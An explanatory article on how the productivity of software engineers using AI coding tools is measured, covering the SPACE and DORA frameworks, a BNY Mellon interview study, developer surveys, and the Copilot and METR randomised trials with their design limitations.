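# Short-term and long-term measures of productivity for software engineers who use AI tools

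## What is being measured, and with which tools

Companies have long tried to measure how productively software engineers design, write, test and maintain programs, and researchers have studied the problem for decades without agreeing on a method. AI coding assistants have made the problem more pressing. The term covers any AI tool that helps write software, from one that completes the line a developer is typing to one that takes an assignment and returns working code.

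AI tools increase the amount of code that engineers produce, and most measures of productivity show the increase within days or weeks. Other effects take months or years to appear. The tools may improve or weaken engineers' skills, their understanding of the software they maintain, and their colleagues' ability to change the code they leave behind. A company that wants to know whether AI has made its engineers more productive has to decide how many of these slower effects to count.

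### From a written line to a released product

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers save a delivery address. A colleague describes the feature in an issue tracker, a shared list of tasks, and a developer takes it on. She edits several files on a branch, her own copy of the code. As she works, she groups related edits into commits, which are described, reversible changes recorded by a version-control system, usually Git. Once the feature works, she opens a pull request, which asks her colleagues to accept the change into the shared code. They review it and may ask for corrections, then one of them merges it into the main branch of the repository, the project's store of files. From time to time the team packages the repository as a release, a numbered version for people to use. A team that runs a website will usually deploy the new version, which means installing it on the machines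 that serve customers.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, treat this sequence as a hierarchy of six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer bundles the output of the layer below, which requires review, coordination and design decisions. An engineer who writes twice as many lines therefore does not necessarily release twice as many products. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that carries over to the next.

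In code review, a second person traditionally reads the code before it is merged into the shared version, so at least two people know what it does. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the exact percentage calls for some caution. Even so, a merged pull request is no longer good evidence that a second person has read the change.

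### Three generations of tools

GitHub Copilot, which the code-hosting company GitHub launched in June 2022, was the first widely adopted AI coding assistant. It began as an autocomplete tool that proposed the next few lines as the developer typed. She accepted or ignored them, remained the author of each file, and decided where every piece of code went.

Early in 2025 several companies moved to coding agents, which can edit files and run commands. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the codebase, proposes edits across several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The developer watches, approves changes and remains responsible for fitting them into the product. Cursor works this way inside a code editor, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do so from a command line. Demirer and colleagues call these tools synchronous agents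 because developer and agent work at the same time.

An asynchronous agent works alone. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue as she would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote machine, finds and edits the relevant code, runs tests and prepares a draft pull request, which the developer looks at when the work is finished. The two kinds of agent overlap in practice, since Claude Code and Codex can operate in either mode. The real differences are the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it.

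The generation of the tool affects what a measurement means. When a developer uses autocomplete, a commit still represents her own work. An asynchronous agent can produce commits and pull requests while she is in a meeting or asleep, and her name may be attached to changes she has only skimmed. Findings about one generation also do not transfer easily to the next. A study of Copilot in 2022 is largely a study of faster typing, and is weak evidence about engineers who spend their day supervising agents.

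By the middle of 2026, coding agents were in common use. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. In the survey, 90% of respondents said they used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% said they used them daily. On average, they said that agents wrote about 47% of their code entirely, that they wrote 38% themselves with some AI help, and that they wrote 27% by hand. (The averages add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges.) Individual companies give higher figures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). LeMagIT's *90 % du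 code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an October article on Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that Claude, Anthropic's own model, writes 90% of its own code.

Such shares describe how widely engineers use the tools, but they do not measure productivity. If agents write three quarters of a company's code, the company may be producing four times as much code as before, or the same amount.

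### Output per unit of input

Productivity is output divided by input. A steelworks can divide tonnes of steel by hours of labour and compare the result from year to year, because one tonne is much like another. Input can be measured for software too, as hours worked or as the cost of the engineers and their tools. Output is harder to measure, because no two features are alike, and a feature that nobody uses may have taken as long to build as one that brings in half the revenue.

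Researchers have often resorted to lines of code per unit of time, a misleading measure. Suppose the online shop must apply a new discount rule on four of its pages. One engineer writes a 15-line block and pastes it into all four, adding 60 lines. Another writes the 15 lines once as a shared function and calls it with one line on each page, for a total of 19. Both versions work the same for customers, but by lines of code the first engineer is about three times as productive. When the discount changes, somebody must correct the first engineer's code in four places and may miss one, while the second engineer's code needs only one correction. If a colleague later replaces the four copies with one function, she will shrink the codebase by 41 lines, and her measured output for that work will be negative.

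Real figures show a similar gap between volume and value. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). In an Anthropic poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated roughly four times as much output. The two numbers cover different groups and the second is an opinion, so the difference is not a precise measure of surplus code, but it suggests that people close to the work heavily discount the raw count.

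Measuring something broader than lines of code helps only partly. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, 2021) points out that a developer who produces a lot of code may not be producing good code, that good code may not give customers anything they want, and that features customers love may still not help the business. A capable engineer may also look unproductive because her manager gave her an unimportant task. Most software is built by teams, so it is hard to divide the credit.

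### Flows and stocks

Economists distinguish between flows and stocks. A flow is what people produce over a period, such as the features they ship in a month or the pull requests they merge in a week. A stock is what they have at a given moment and carry forward, such as their skills or a sound codebase. Stocks can grow or shrink, and they affect later flows. For example, skilled engineers working on well-organized code will ship more next month than the same number of novices working on messy code.

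Most familiar measures of engineering work, such as time per task, commits and merged pull requests, are short-term indicators because they change within days or weeks of a team adopting a tool. Durable outcomes are results that outlast the task and affect later work. A company can improve its short-term indicators in ways that make durable outcomes worse, and its monthly figures will not show the harm at first.

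In an invented example, a team that ships ten features a month adopts an AI tool and ships 13 in the first month. But the code it now writes is a little harder to work with, so each month's output is 3% lower than the last. A three-month evaluation would find an average gain of 26%. In the tenth month the team would fall below its old rate of ten, and by the twentieth it would have shipped less in total since adoption than it would have without the tool. If the code instead became easier to work with and output rose 3% a month, the same evaluation would badly understate the benefit. In a real team, output varies from month to month, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart from three months of data on features shipped.

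Three durable outcomes matter most when engineers work with AI:

- Technical expertise is what an engineer knows and can do, including debugging, reading code and judging designs. One test of it is independent ability: how well she performs when the AI tool is taken away.
- Ownership of work means understanding a piece of software, feeling that it is one's own, and answering for it. These can come apart. An engineer may be formally responsible for a service whose code she has never read.
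- Maintainability is how easily and safely other people can change the code later. Flaws that make later changes slower or riskier are technical debt, on the analogy of a loan that lets a team move quickly now and charges interest afterwards.

Expertise belongs to an engineer, and the company loses it when she leaves. Maintainability belongs to the code, and a team inherits it whoever wrote the code. Ownership is a relation between engineers and code, so a reorganisation can end it overnight without changing the code or anyone's skills.

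### Two established frameworks

Engineering managers already have better ways to measure productivity than counting lines of code. The SPACE framework, which Forsgren and colleagues published in 2021, is named for the initials of its five dimensions. Its central claim is that no single number can capture productivity. The table gives examples, including how each dimension applies to code review.

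| Dimension | What it covers | Example measure | Applied to code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How fulfilled and healthy developers are | Survey answers on burnout | Whether developers value reviewing or resent their share of it |
| Performance | The outcome of the work | Absence of bugs; customer adoption | Speed of reviews |
| Activity | Counts of actions | Commits; pull requests | Number of reviews completed |
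| Communication and collaboration | How people share information and work together | Onboarding time for new members | Thoughtfulness of reviewers' comments |
| Efficiency and flow | Progress without interruption or delay | Number of handoffs | Interruptions for the reviewer, waiting for the author |

Forsgren and colleagues recommend choosing measures from at least three dimensions of productivity. A team that already counts commits learns little by also counting pull requests, because both measure activity. A good combination shows trade-offs, so if a team speeds up by letting bugs through, one measure improves and another gets worse.

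DORA has a narrower subject: how quickly and safely a team gets finished changes to its users. The name originally stood for DevOps Research and Assessment, a research programme that began publishing in 2014 and now belongs to Google. For years it used four measures. The current version, which Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, sets out, has five. Three describe throughput:

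- change lead time, from commit to deployment;
- deployment frequency;
- failed deployment recovery time, which is how long a team takes to recover from a deployment that needs immediate intervention.

Two describe instability:

- change fail rate, the proportion of deployments that need such intervention;
- deployment rework rate, the proportion that are unplanned and result from an incident.

DORA's researchers added the rework rate in 2024 (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*) and treat reliability as a separate, operational matter. Harvey advises teams to apply the measures to one application at a time and never to make them targets, because people who must hit a number will find ways to do so that defeat its purpose.

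DORA's lead time begins at the commit, so it does not capture the hours an engineer saves by using AI to write code. Those savings can appear in DORA's metrics only indirectly, for instance if the team deploys more often.

SPACE and DORA both measure little about durable outcomes. For *Beyond the Commit* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues interviewed developers at the bank BNY Mellon and identified six factors of productivity. They found two of these, long-term technical expertise and ownership of work, in neither framework. That is slightly unfair to SPACE, because Forsgren and colleagues mention mentoring and knowledge sharing as valuable work that usually goes unmeasured, and their example measures include how easily people can find expertise. But these measures concern how knowledge moves around a team, and would not show that each member knows less than a year ago. Both frameworks also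 cover maintainability poorly. SPACE's performance dimension covers whether software works today, and DORA's instability measures would detect brittle code only once it had begun to break.

Engineering Enablement's *Five years later* covers a 2026 panel of all six creators of SPACE, who seem to agree on keeping the five dimensions but giving new attention to trust, deskilling and the loss of overall understanding as AI writes more of a codebase. One of them, Jenna Butler, observed that lines of code and pull requests were being used as measures again, years after researchers had explained why they mislead on their own.

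### How researchers isolate the effect of a tool

Whatever researchers measure, they have to show that the tool caused the change. In a randomised trial, they assign developers or individual tasks at random to one of two groups, with AI or without it. This tends to balance skill, motivation and task difficulty between the groups, so in a large enough trial, a clear difference in results is very likely due to the tool. Long trials are expensive, though, and most cover only hours or weeks of work.

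In a difference-in-differences study, the researcher compares the change in a group that adopts a tool with the change over the same period in a similar group that does not, without assigning who adopts it. If adopters go from 20 merged pull requests a month to 30 while the others go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is six, and the other four are attributed to causes that affected both groups. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, and researchers usually check whether their trends matched before adoption. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, apply a staggered version to 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times.

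Developers who adopt AI tools are seldom typical. They may pick up a new tool just as they enter a busy stretch, and the extra work will then look like an effect of the tool. Demirer and colleagues dealt with this by pairing each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, and by running the same analysis on coding tools that contain no AI. They also chose the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters now use AI privately. Nine in ten professional developers use agents every week, so it is becoming hard to find a comparison group that doesn't use AI, especially for long-term outcomes, where the comparison has to hold for years.

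## What developers say should count

One way to decide which effects of AI to count is to ask the engineers who use it. Chen and colleagues did this at BNY Mellon. They surveyed developers about GitHub Copilot, the assistant the bank provided, and then interviewed a few of them about what productivity meant in their own work.

### Satisfaction and time saved

About 8,000 of the bank's engineers completed a general survey of their working conditions, and 2,989 of them answered its two questions about Copilot. They rated their satisfaction with the tool on a five-point scale and estimated how much time it saved them in an average week, choosing from five options from none to more than two hours.

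The answers seem inconsistent. Although 86% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied, around 60% said they saved less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Some commenters complained that Copilot repeated the same wrong answer when asked to fix a mistake, or that it was weak in the programming language C#.

Among the 2,754 engineers who answered both questions, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between the two answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answers rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 that they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for, so the time developers say they save accounts for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than 30 minutes a week,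 while more than 100 reported saving over two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied.

The true link may be somewhat stronger. The time question put a developer who saved two and a half hours in the same category as one who saved ten, and most people gave similar answers on satisfaction, both of which tend to lower a correlation. Even so, a company that asked only one of the two questions would have been misled, whichever it chose.

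Surveys of time saved also conflict. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), Atlassian found that the share of developers who said they saved ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. In *AI in engineering* (2026), from DX, whose platform BNY Mellon used for its survey, developers at a different set of companies report saving more time every quarter. Both trends may be real, since the two surveys asked different people. But developers have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, which becomes harder to remember the longer they use the tools. Their estimates may also differ a good deal from the savings an experimenter would measure.

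### Six factors

Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 people from several parts of the bank: three early-career developers with less than three years' experience, five mid-career developers and three managers. They sorted the answers into six factors, two about writing code, two about getting it into service and two about the longer term.

Self-sufficiency is how far a developer can get without asking for help. Before Copilot, one interviewee said, getting unstuck could mean pestering colleagues one at a time and then searching Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Another, who worked on projects that required upgrading 30 to 40 libraries (packages of reusable code), had stopped visiting Stack Overflow. Interviewees saw greater self-sufficiency as a gain. It probably is for the individual, but the benefit to a team is less clear, because a developer who asks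 a colleague for help also shows that colleague what she is working on.

AI assistants can raise or lower frustration and cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. They can spare developers tedious work, but developers then have to check what they produce. One interviewee had to copy suggestions carefully in case they included an extra change that was easy to miss. Another asked Copilot the same thing four or five times before getting a correct answer.

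The rate of task completion is the factor closest to what companies already measure. One developer described a five-day task, with three days of writing and two of testing, and asked whether Copilot could do the writing in one. If it could, and testing still took two days, the task would take three days instead of five. Another developer objected that the amount of code mattered less than how critical the work was and what the company gained from it. A manager said the bank still struggled to measure any of this and relied on developers' impressions.

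Ease of peer review shows how a developer's use of AI affects colleagues. One interviewee often saw junior developers submit code optimised for the wrong thing, which left other people to fix it. A manager wondered how thoroughly juniors were testing their work. Experienced reviewers, however, could use Copilot to summarise a change before reading it. The time a code author saves is therefore an unreliable guide to the time the team saves, since reviewing the code may take up the difference.

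Interviewees disagreed most about technical expertise. One manager worried that a new team member who needs to learn a technology will simply accept code that works. A mid-career developer recalled reading "tons and tons of stack traces", which list the functions running when a program failed, and said the practice had helped later. Another manager shared these worries but compared some skills to handwriting and thought juniors might no longer need them. A third manager pointed out that Copilot can also teach developers, for instance by giving examples of security topics new to them.

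A decline in expertise is hard to interpret because the lost skill may no longer matter. If reading stack traces is like handwriting, a company loses little when its engineers forget how to do it, but the loss is serious if they still need it to find out why a payment system has failed. Two companies could observe the same decline and reasonably disagree about whether productivity had fallen.

Several developers took pride in owning their work, that is, in having written a piece of software themselves and feeling accountable for it. One also gave a practical reason to value ownership, which is that when software fails in service, the person who wrote most of it knows where to look, so the team fixes it sooner. If so, ownership can benefit the company even if developers feel no pride in the work.

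### The same tool on different work

Chen and colleagues also asked which jobs Copilot did well. The table shows the three that interviewees mentioned most.

| Use | What interviewees thought Copilot improved | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new features | Frustration, mental effort, development time | Junior developers' expertise; ownership |
| Improving existing code | Little | Speed of completion; ease of review |
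| Writing tests and documentation | Frustration, speed of completion | Whether developers still think about what the tests should cover |

Short-term and long-term outcomes conflict most clearly when developers use AI to build new features. This use saves development time, but it is also where interviewees feared most for skill and ownership.

The hard part of changing existing code is knowing what to change, and the change itself may be only a few lines. One manager estimated that 70–80% of the time goes on reading code and 10–20% on writing it. By that estimate, a tool that made writing instantaneous would cut the total time by a fifth at most. Writing tends to be a larger share of the work for tests, and one developer said that test work that used to take a day now took an hour.

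A company's average result therefore depends on its mix of work, and a bank with a lot of old code might report small savings even from a good tool. The finding about existing code is probably the most outdated, because coding agents can now search and read a codebase themselves.

### Whether earlier work left out expertise and ownership

Chen and colleagues found that neither SPACE nor DORA includes self-sufficiency, expertise or ownership, and they are right about the frameworks' measures. SPACE's "developer efficacy" is about whether developers have the tools and resources they need, not their skill. Chen and colleagues also list no earlier study that examined expertise or ownership.

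Their claim about earlier research is too strong. DORA's own researchers had already asked about ownership in the survey behind Google's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025). Developers rated statements such as "The code I write is MY code", and the researchers estimated a 21% probability that AI use weakens this feeling and a 78% probability that it does not. They also asked developers which of eight skills mattered most for their job. Heavier AI users gave more weight to writing prompts and, surprisingly, to memorising the syntax of programming languages. AI use made no difference to how important developers considered the other six skills, which included reading code and understanding the team's codebase.

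Weisz, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*, surveyed 669 users of IBM's internal assistant in the summer of 2024 and asked who counted as the author of code in various situations. When developers read the assistant's code but implemented the feature themselves, 57.5% considered themselves the sole author. When they pasted in its code unchanged, 53.7% considered the assistant the sole author. Some respondents also feared losing their skills, and one expected developers to end up "doing a worse job of maintaining larger amounts of worse code".

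Other researchers had surveyed developers about how they felt about ownership and skill before Chen and colleagues did. But none of them tested what the developers could do or how well they understood their code, or went back to the same people later to see whether either had changed.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

The BNY Mellon study covers one company and one main tool, and Chen and colleagues left coding agents out of its scope. In DX's *Mapping the new SDLC at BNY*, Jason Valentino, a co-author who oversees the bank's developer tools, describes how the bank has since applied AI to planning, peer review, testing and compliance as well as coding. Three of the study's five authors, including Valentino, worked for the bank, which had an interest in the results, though the results were not especially favorable to Copilot.

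Eleven interviews can show that a concern exists, but not how common it is or whether it is justified. No interviewee had measured a loss of skill, and the fears about expertise were mostly about other people. On this topic, Chen and colleagues quote three managers and one mid-career developer, but nobody from the early-career group whose learning was in question. Managers do see juniors' code in review, so their worry deserves attention, but engineers have long doubted the next generation's training. The evidence on ownership is more direct, because the four interviewees they cite are all developers, one of them early-career, who were describing their own experience.

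### The same engineers six months later

It takes more than one round of questions to show whether opinions change as people get used to a tool. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first wave had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, with 95 people in both. Participants came from 28 countries, with 41% from New Zealand, and all were using AI coding assistants, most commonly Copilot and ChatGPT.

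Opinions about productivity hardly changed. In each wave, 84% said AI had improved their productivity. Of those who answered twice, 77% gave the same rating both times, and nobody switched to saying AI had made them less productive.

Developer experience, meaning how the work feels to the person doing it, was less steady. Vella and Blincoe asked about three parts of it: feedback loops (how quickly and effectively a developer gets and acts on information about her work), cognitive load, and flow (being able to concentrate without interruption). Participants rated the effect of AI on each from 1, much worse, to 5, much better, with 3 meaning no difference. These are the average ratings of the 94 people who answered these questions in both waves:

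| Part of developer experience | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | 3.73 | 3.95 |
| Cognitive load | 3.74 | 3.60 |
| Flow | 3.54 | 3.36 |

Only the improvement in feedback loops was statistically significant. But the share of people who thought AI had worsened at least one of the three rose from 14% (about 13 people) to 27% (about 25). Flow was the most common complaint. One participant wrote that using AI "does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process".

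Vella and Blincoe call this combination a "productivity-experience paradox", which is a rather strong name for the evidence. All three averages stayed above the neutral point, the two declines could be due to chance, and the 27% includes people who may have rated the other two parts as improved. But the sample was too small to detect a modest decline reliably. The results are also probably too positive, because people who had given up on AI could not take part, and those who had become dissatisfied with it may have been less likely to return for the second wave.

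By the second wave, 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code, and among those who answered twice, work had shifted towards reviewing, testing and debugging. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI tool, judging its output and correcting it. Much of this happens before there is a commit or pull request to count, so a developer could work hard at it all morning and leave little trace in her company's activity data.

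Participants also ranked their concerns about AI tools, and maintainability was the top concern for 3% in the first wave and 19% in the second. It was the only concern whose ranking changed significantly among those who answered twice. Maintainability is not one of the six factors from BNY Mellon, which suggests that a single round of interviews can miss a problem that developers notice only after working with the code for a while. Other explanations are possible, since 82% of those who answered twice had changed their combination of tools between the waves.

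### Satisfaction as an early warning

Satisfaction is easy to survey, and it might fall before output does. According to *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, a drop in satisfaction could signal coming burnout and lower productivity. It gives the example of developers who moved to working from home during the Covid-19 pandemic. They committed more code and merged changes faster, but some were close to burning out, which activity data alone would not have shown.

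That argument is about satisfaction with the job, whereas the BNY Mellon question was about satisfaction with a tool. A developer may like Copilot and still dislike what her job has become. Google's researchers found that heavier users of AI reported spending more of their time on valuable work, but no less burnout or friction. One possible reason is that employers respond to faster work by asking for more of it. Some of Google's interviewees described tighter deadlines, and a participant in the IBM study by Weisz and colleagues said that management now expected more from each sprint, a short fixed period of planned work. Developers in that position could save time every week without feeling better off.

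Averages can also hide problems. At IBM, average ratings for ease, quality and speed of work were all slightly positive, but 42.6% of respondents did not feel that the assistant had made them more effective.

Vella and Blincoe partly tested the early-warning idea. In their first wave, developers who reported better flow tended to report higher productivity, with a correlation of 0.49, but in the second wave the correlation was only 0.20. Changes in a developer's experience also did not track changes in their productivity rating. Perhaps flow matters less when a tool writes much of the code, since the developer no longer needs long stretches of concentration. Or the damage to productivity may take longer than six months to show, as one would expect if satisfaction is a leading indicator. Two waves of self-reported data are not enough to tell. A better test would follow the same engineers for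 several years and compare their answers with measured output and with who leaves the company.

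## Time saved on a single task

Developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them, and the simplest way to check is to time them in a randomised trial. The effect is the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one. If a task takes an average of 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, the effect is −20%.

Percentages for time saved are easy to misread because people use "50% faster" and "100% faster" for the same result. A developer who needs 50% less time per task can finish 100% more tasks in a day.

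### The Copilot trial

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues reported the best-known early figure in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available, they hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it.

All participants wrote a toy HTTP server, a program that answers browsers' requests for web pages, in JavaScript. Timing ran from when a participant received a template project to when their code first passed all 12 automatic tests. The 35 people in each group who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 21% to 89%.

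Peng and colleagues chose a standard task because a fixed job with a clear finish can be timed precisely. Engineers can't improve their results by writing longer code or splitting the work into more pull requests. Time saved is also easy to convert into money. Peng and colleagues noted that Americans in computer and mathematical occupations earned about $465 billion in 2021, so a gain of the size they measured across all of those workers would noticeably affect the economy. Any company can make the same calculation for its own payroll, which helps to explain why time per task became the usual headline figure.

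The task Peng and colleagues set was not much like ordinary work, though. It was small and self-contained, and a simple web server probably resembles much of the code the model was trained on. Participants earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, so they had good reason to stop as soon as the tests passed. The researchers did not examine code quality, and three of the four worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Their figure is reasonable evidence about autocomplete on a small new program.

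### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025 that was much closer to everyday work (Becker, Rush et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

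Each developer listed real tasks from her project, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether she could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their own times, including time spent on corrections that reviewers asked for. Most recorded their screens as they worked. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

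METR (2026) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, but a substantial speed-up in this setting would be hard to reconcile with the data.

Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip that decided whether they could use AI, the AI could not make a task look bigger or smaller than it was. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on the tasks where they could use AI, so a manager counting lines would have seen a large gain even though the work took longer.

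Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- the developers were too optimistic about AI;
- they already knew their code very well;
- the projects were large and complex;
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects;
- its suggestions were unreliable.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The sample was too small to establish how much any one cause contributed. Becker and colleagues also warned against generalising, since their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

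Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, as is the 55.8% figure. The 19% trial's findings about self-assessment have held up better.

### Perceived and measured speed

Before starting, the developers in METR's study forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had spent 80 minutes when they had spent about 119. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts whom Becker and colleagues consulted were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

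The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They could generally tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI affected the time a task took.

One likely reason developers misjudged the time they saved is that, like people answering surveys on the subject, they had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing them and sitting idle. Some found this way of working easier, which may also have made the time seem shorter.

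People can also underestimate the gain. In the Copilot trial, participants guessed that the tool gave them a 35% gain, well below the measured one. Those who had worked without Copilot made the same average guess after watching a one-minute video about it. METR's developers lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20% after using the tools. In both trials, people's answers seem to have reflected their expectations of AI more than their experience of it.

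A company cannot correct survey results by subtracting a standard percentage, because the error can go in either direction. The weekly savings that BNY Mellon's engineers reported could be too high or too low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gave little weight to a survey that Anthropic had cited in a February 2026 risk report, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

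### The follow-up trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed as the tools improved. Ten of the original 16 developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, under the same design as the first experiment. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

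| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero, so the data do not rule out a small slowdown. Some people still began to cite the 18% as an established productivity gain. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR had not claimed this. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of selection effects, which are errors that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out.

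The selection happened partly because more developers declined to take part, as they did not want to do half of their work without AI. These were probably the people who expected the most from it, so the trial lost those with the largest savings, and the estimated saving was too small.

Second, between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. This also makes the estimated saving too small, and a few missing tasks can reduce it a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 3 hours 48 minutes and the other two to 24 minutes. She saves 22% of her time across all ten tasks, but if she holds back the two on which AI saves the most time, the trial will record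 a saving of 5%.

METR noticed several other problems. It did not say which way each of them pushes the estimate, but the likely direction can be worked out:

| Problem | Likely effect on the estimated saving |
|---|---|
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, if the lower rate mainly put off people who dislike working without AI |
| Some developers did not finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them | Too small, if the abandoned tasks were the slow ones |
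| Developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to log their time | Too small if they logged the whole wait, too large if they forgot the minutes spent checking on the agent |
| Code quality, tests and documentation differed with and without AI | Too small if the work done with AI was better, too large if it was worse |

Most of these errors make AI look less useful than it was. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. However, it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

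The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated an overall time saving of 6%, with 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. To gauge how much the missing data might matter, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of those in the data, which raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

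The exercise is useful, but the true saving could be more than 20%. Half is a high guess for the share of missing tasks, since METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks. But TFD inferred the savings on missing tasks from the savings on submitted tasks, which are a poor guide to a job that AI cuts from 20 hours to two.

### Comparing two AI models

METR considered several ways around the problem. It could pay more and run shorter, more intensive experiments. It could assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, so that nobody would choose tasks with the coin flip in mind, but even more people would refuse to join. The forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests reusing old tasks for which researchers already know how long people took without AI. The tasks must not be in the models' training data, which rules out many of them.

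In November 2026, METR tried a different design, in which every participant used AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human work to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the results that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

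This design avoids the worst problems of the follow-up trial. Participants never have to work without AI, so they have no reason to refuse on those grounds, and they cannot hold back tasks. Counting active human hours also reduces the difficulty of logging time while an agent works alone.

The pilot cannot show how much time AI saves compared with working without it, because everyone in the pilot used AI. Fable 5 made people 3.6 times as fast as they would have been unaided if Opus 4.6 doubled their speed on this task, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 made no difference. METR could compare each new model with the last and multiply the ratios, but it would still need one comparison with unaided work to calculate the total speedup from AI.

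Unlike most product work, the task had a single number to improve, the script's running time. That number gives quick, unambiguous feedback, which suits an AI agent well. METR ran the pilot to try out the method and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main papers.

### What time per task leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of time per task would miss some of what matters, including quality. The measured time also depends heavily on when timing stops. In the Copilot trial, it stopped when the code passed the tests, but code can pass tests and still be unacceptable. According to a March 2026 item in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing pull requests that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. METR's 2025 trial accounted for quality better because developers included the time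 they spent on corrections after review, and the projects had strict standards. But reviewers see only the finished change and may not notice that one developer wrote fuller documentation or more tests than another.

Time per task also misses changes in which tasks people choose to do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three gains from AI: the gain on the tasks a person would do without AI, the gain on the tasks she does once she has it, and the gain in the value of her work. The gain in value should fall between the other two.

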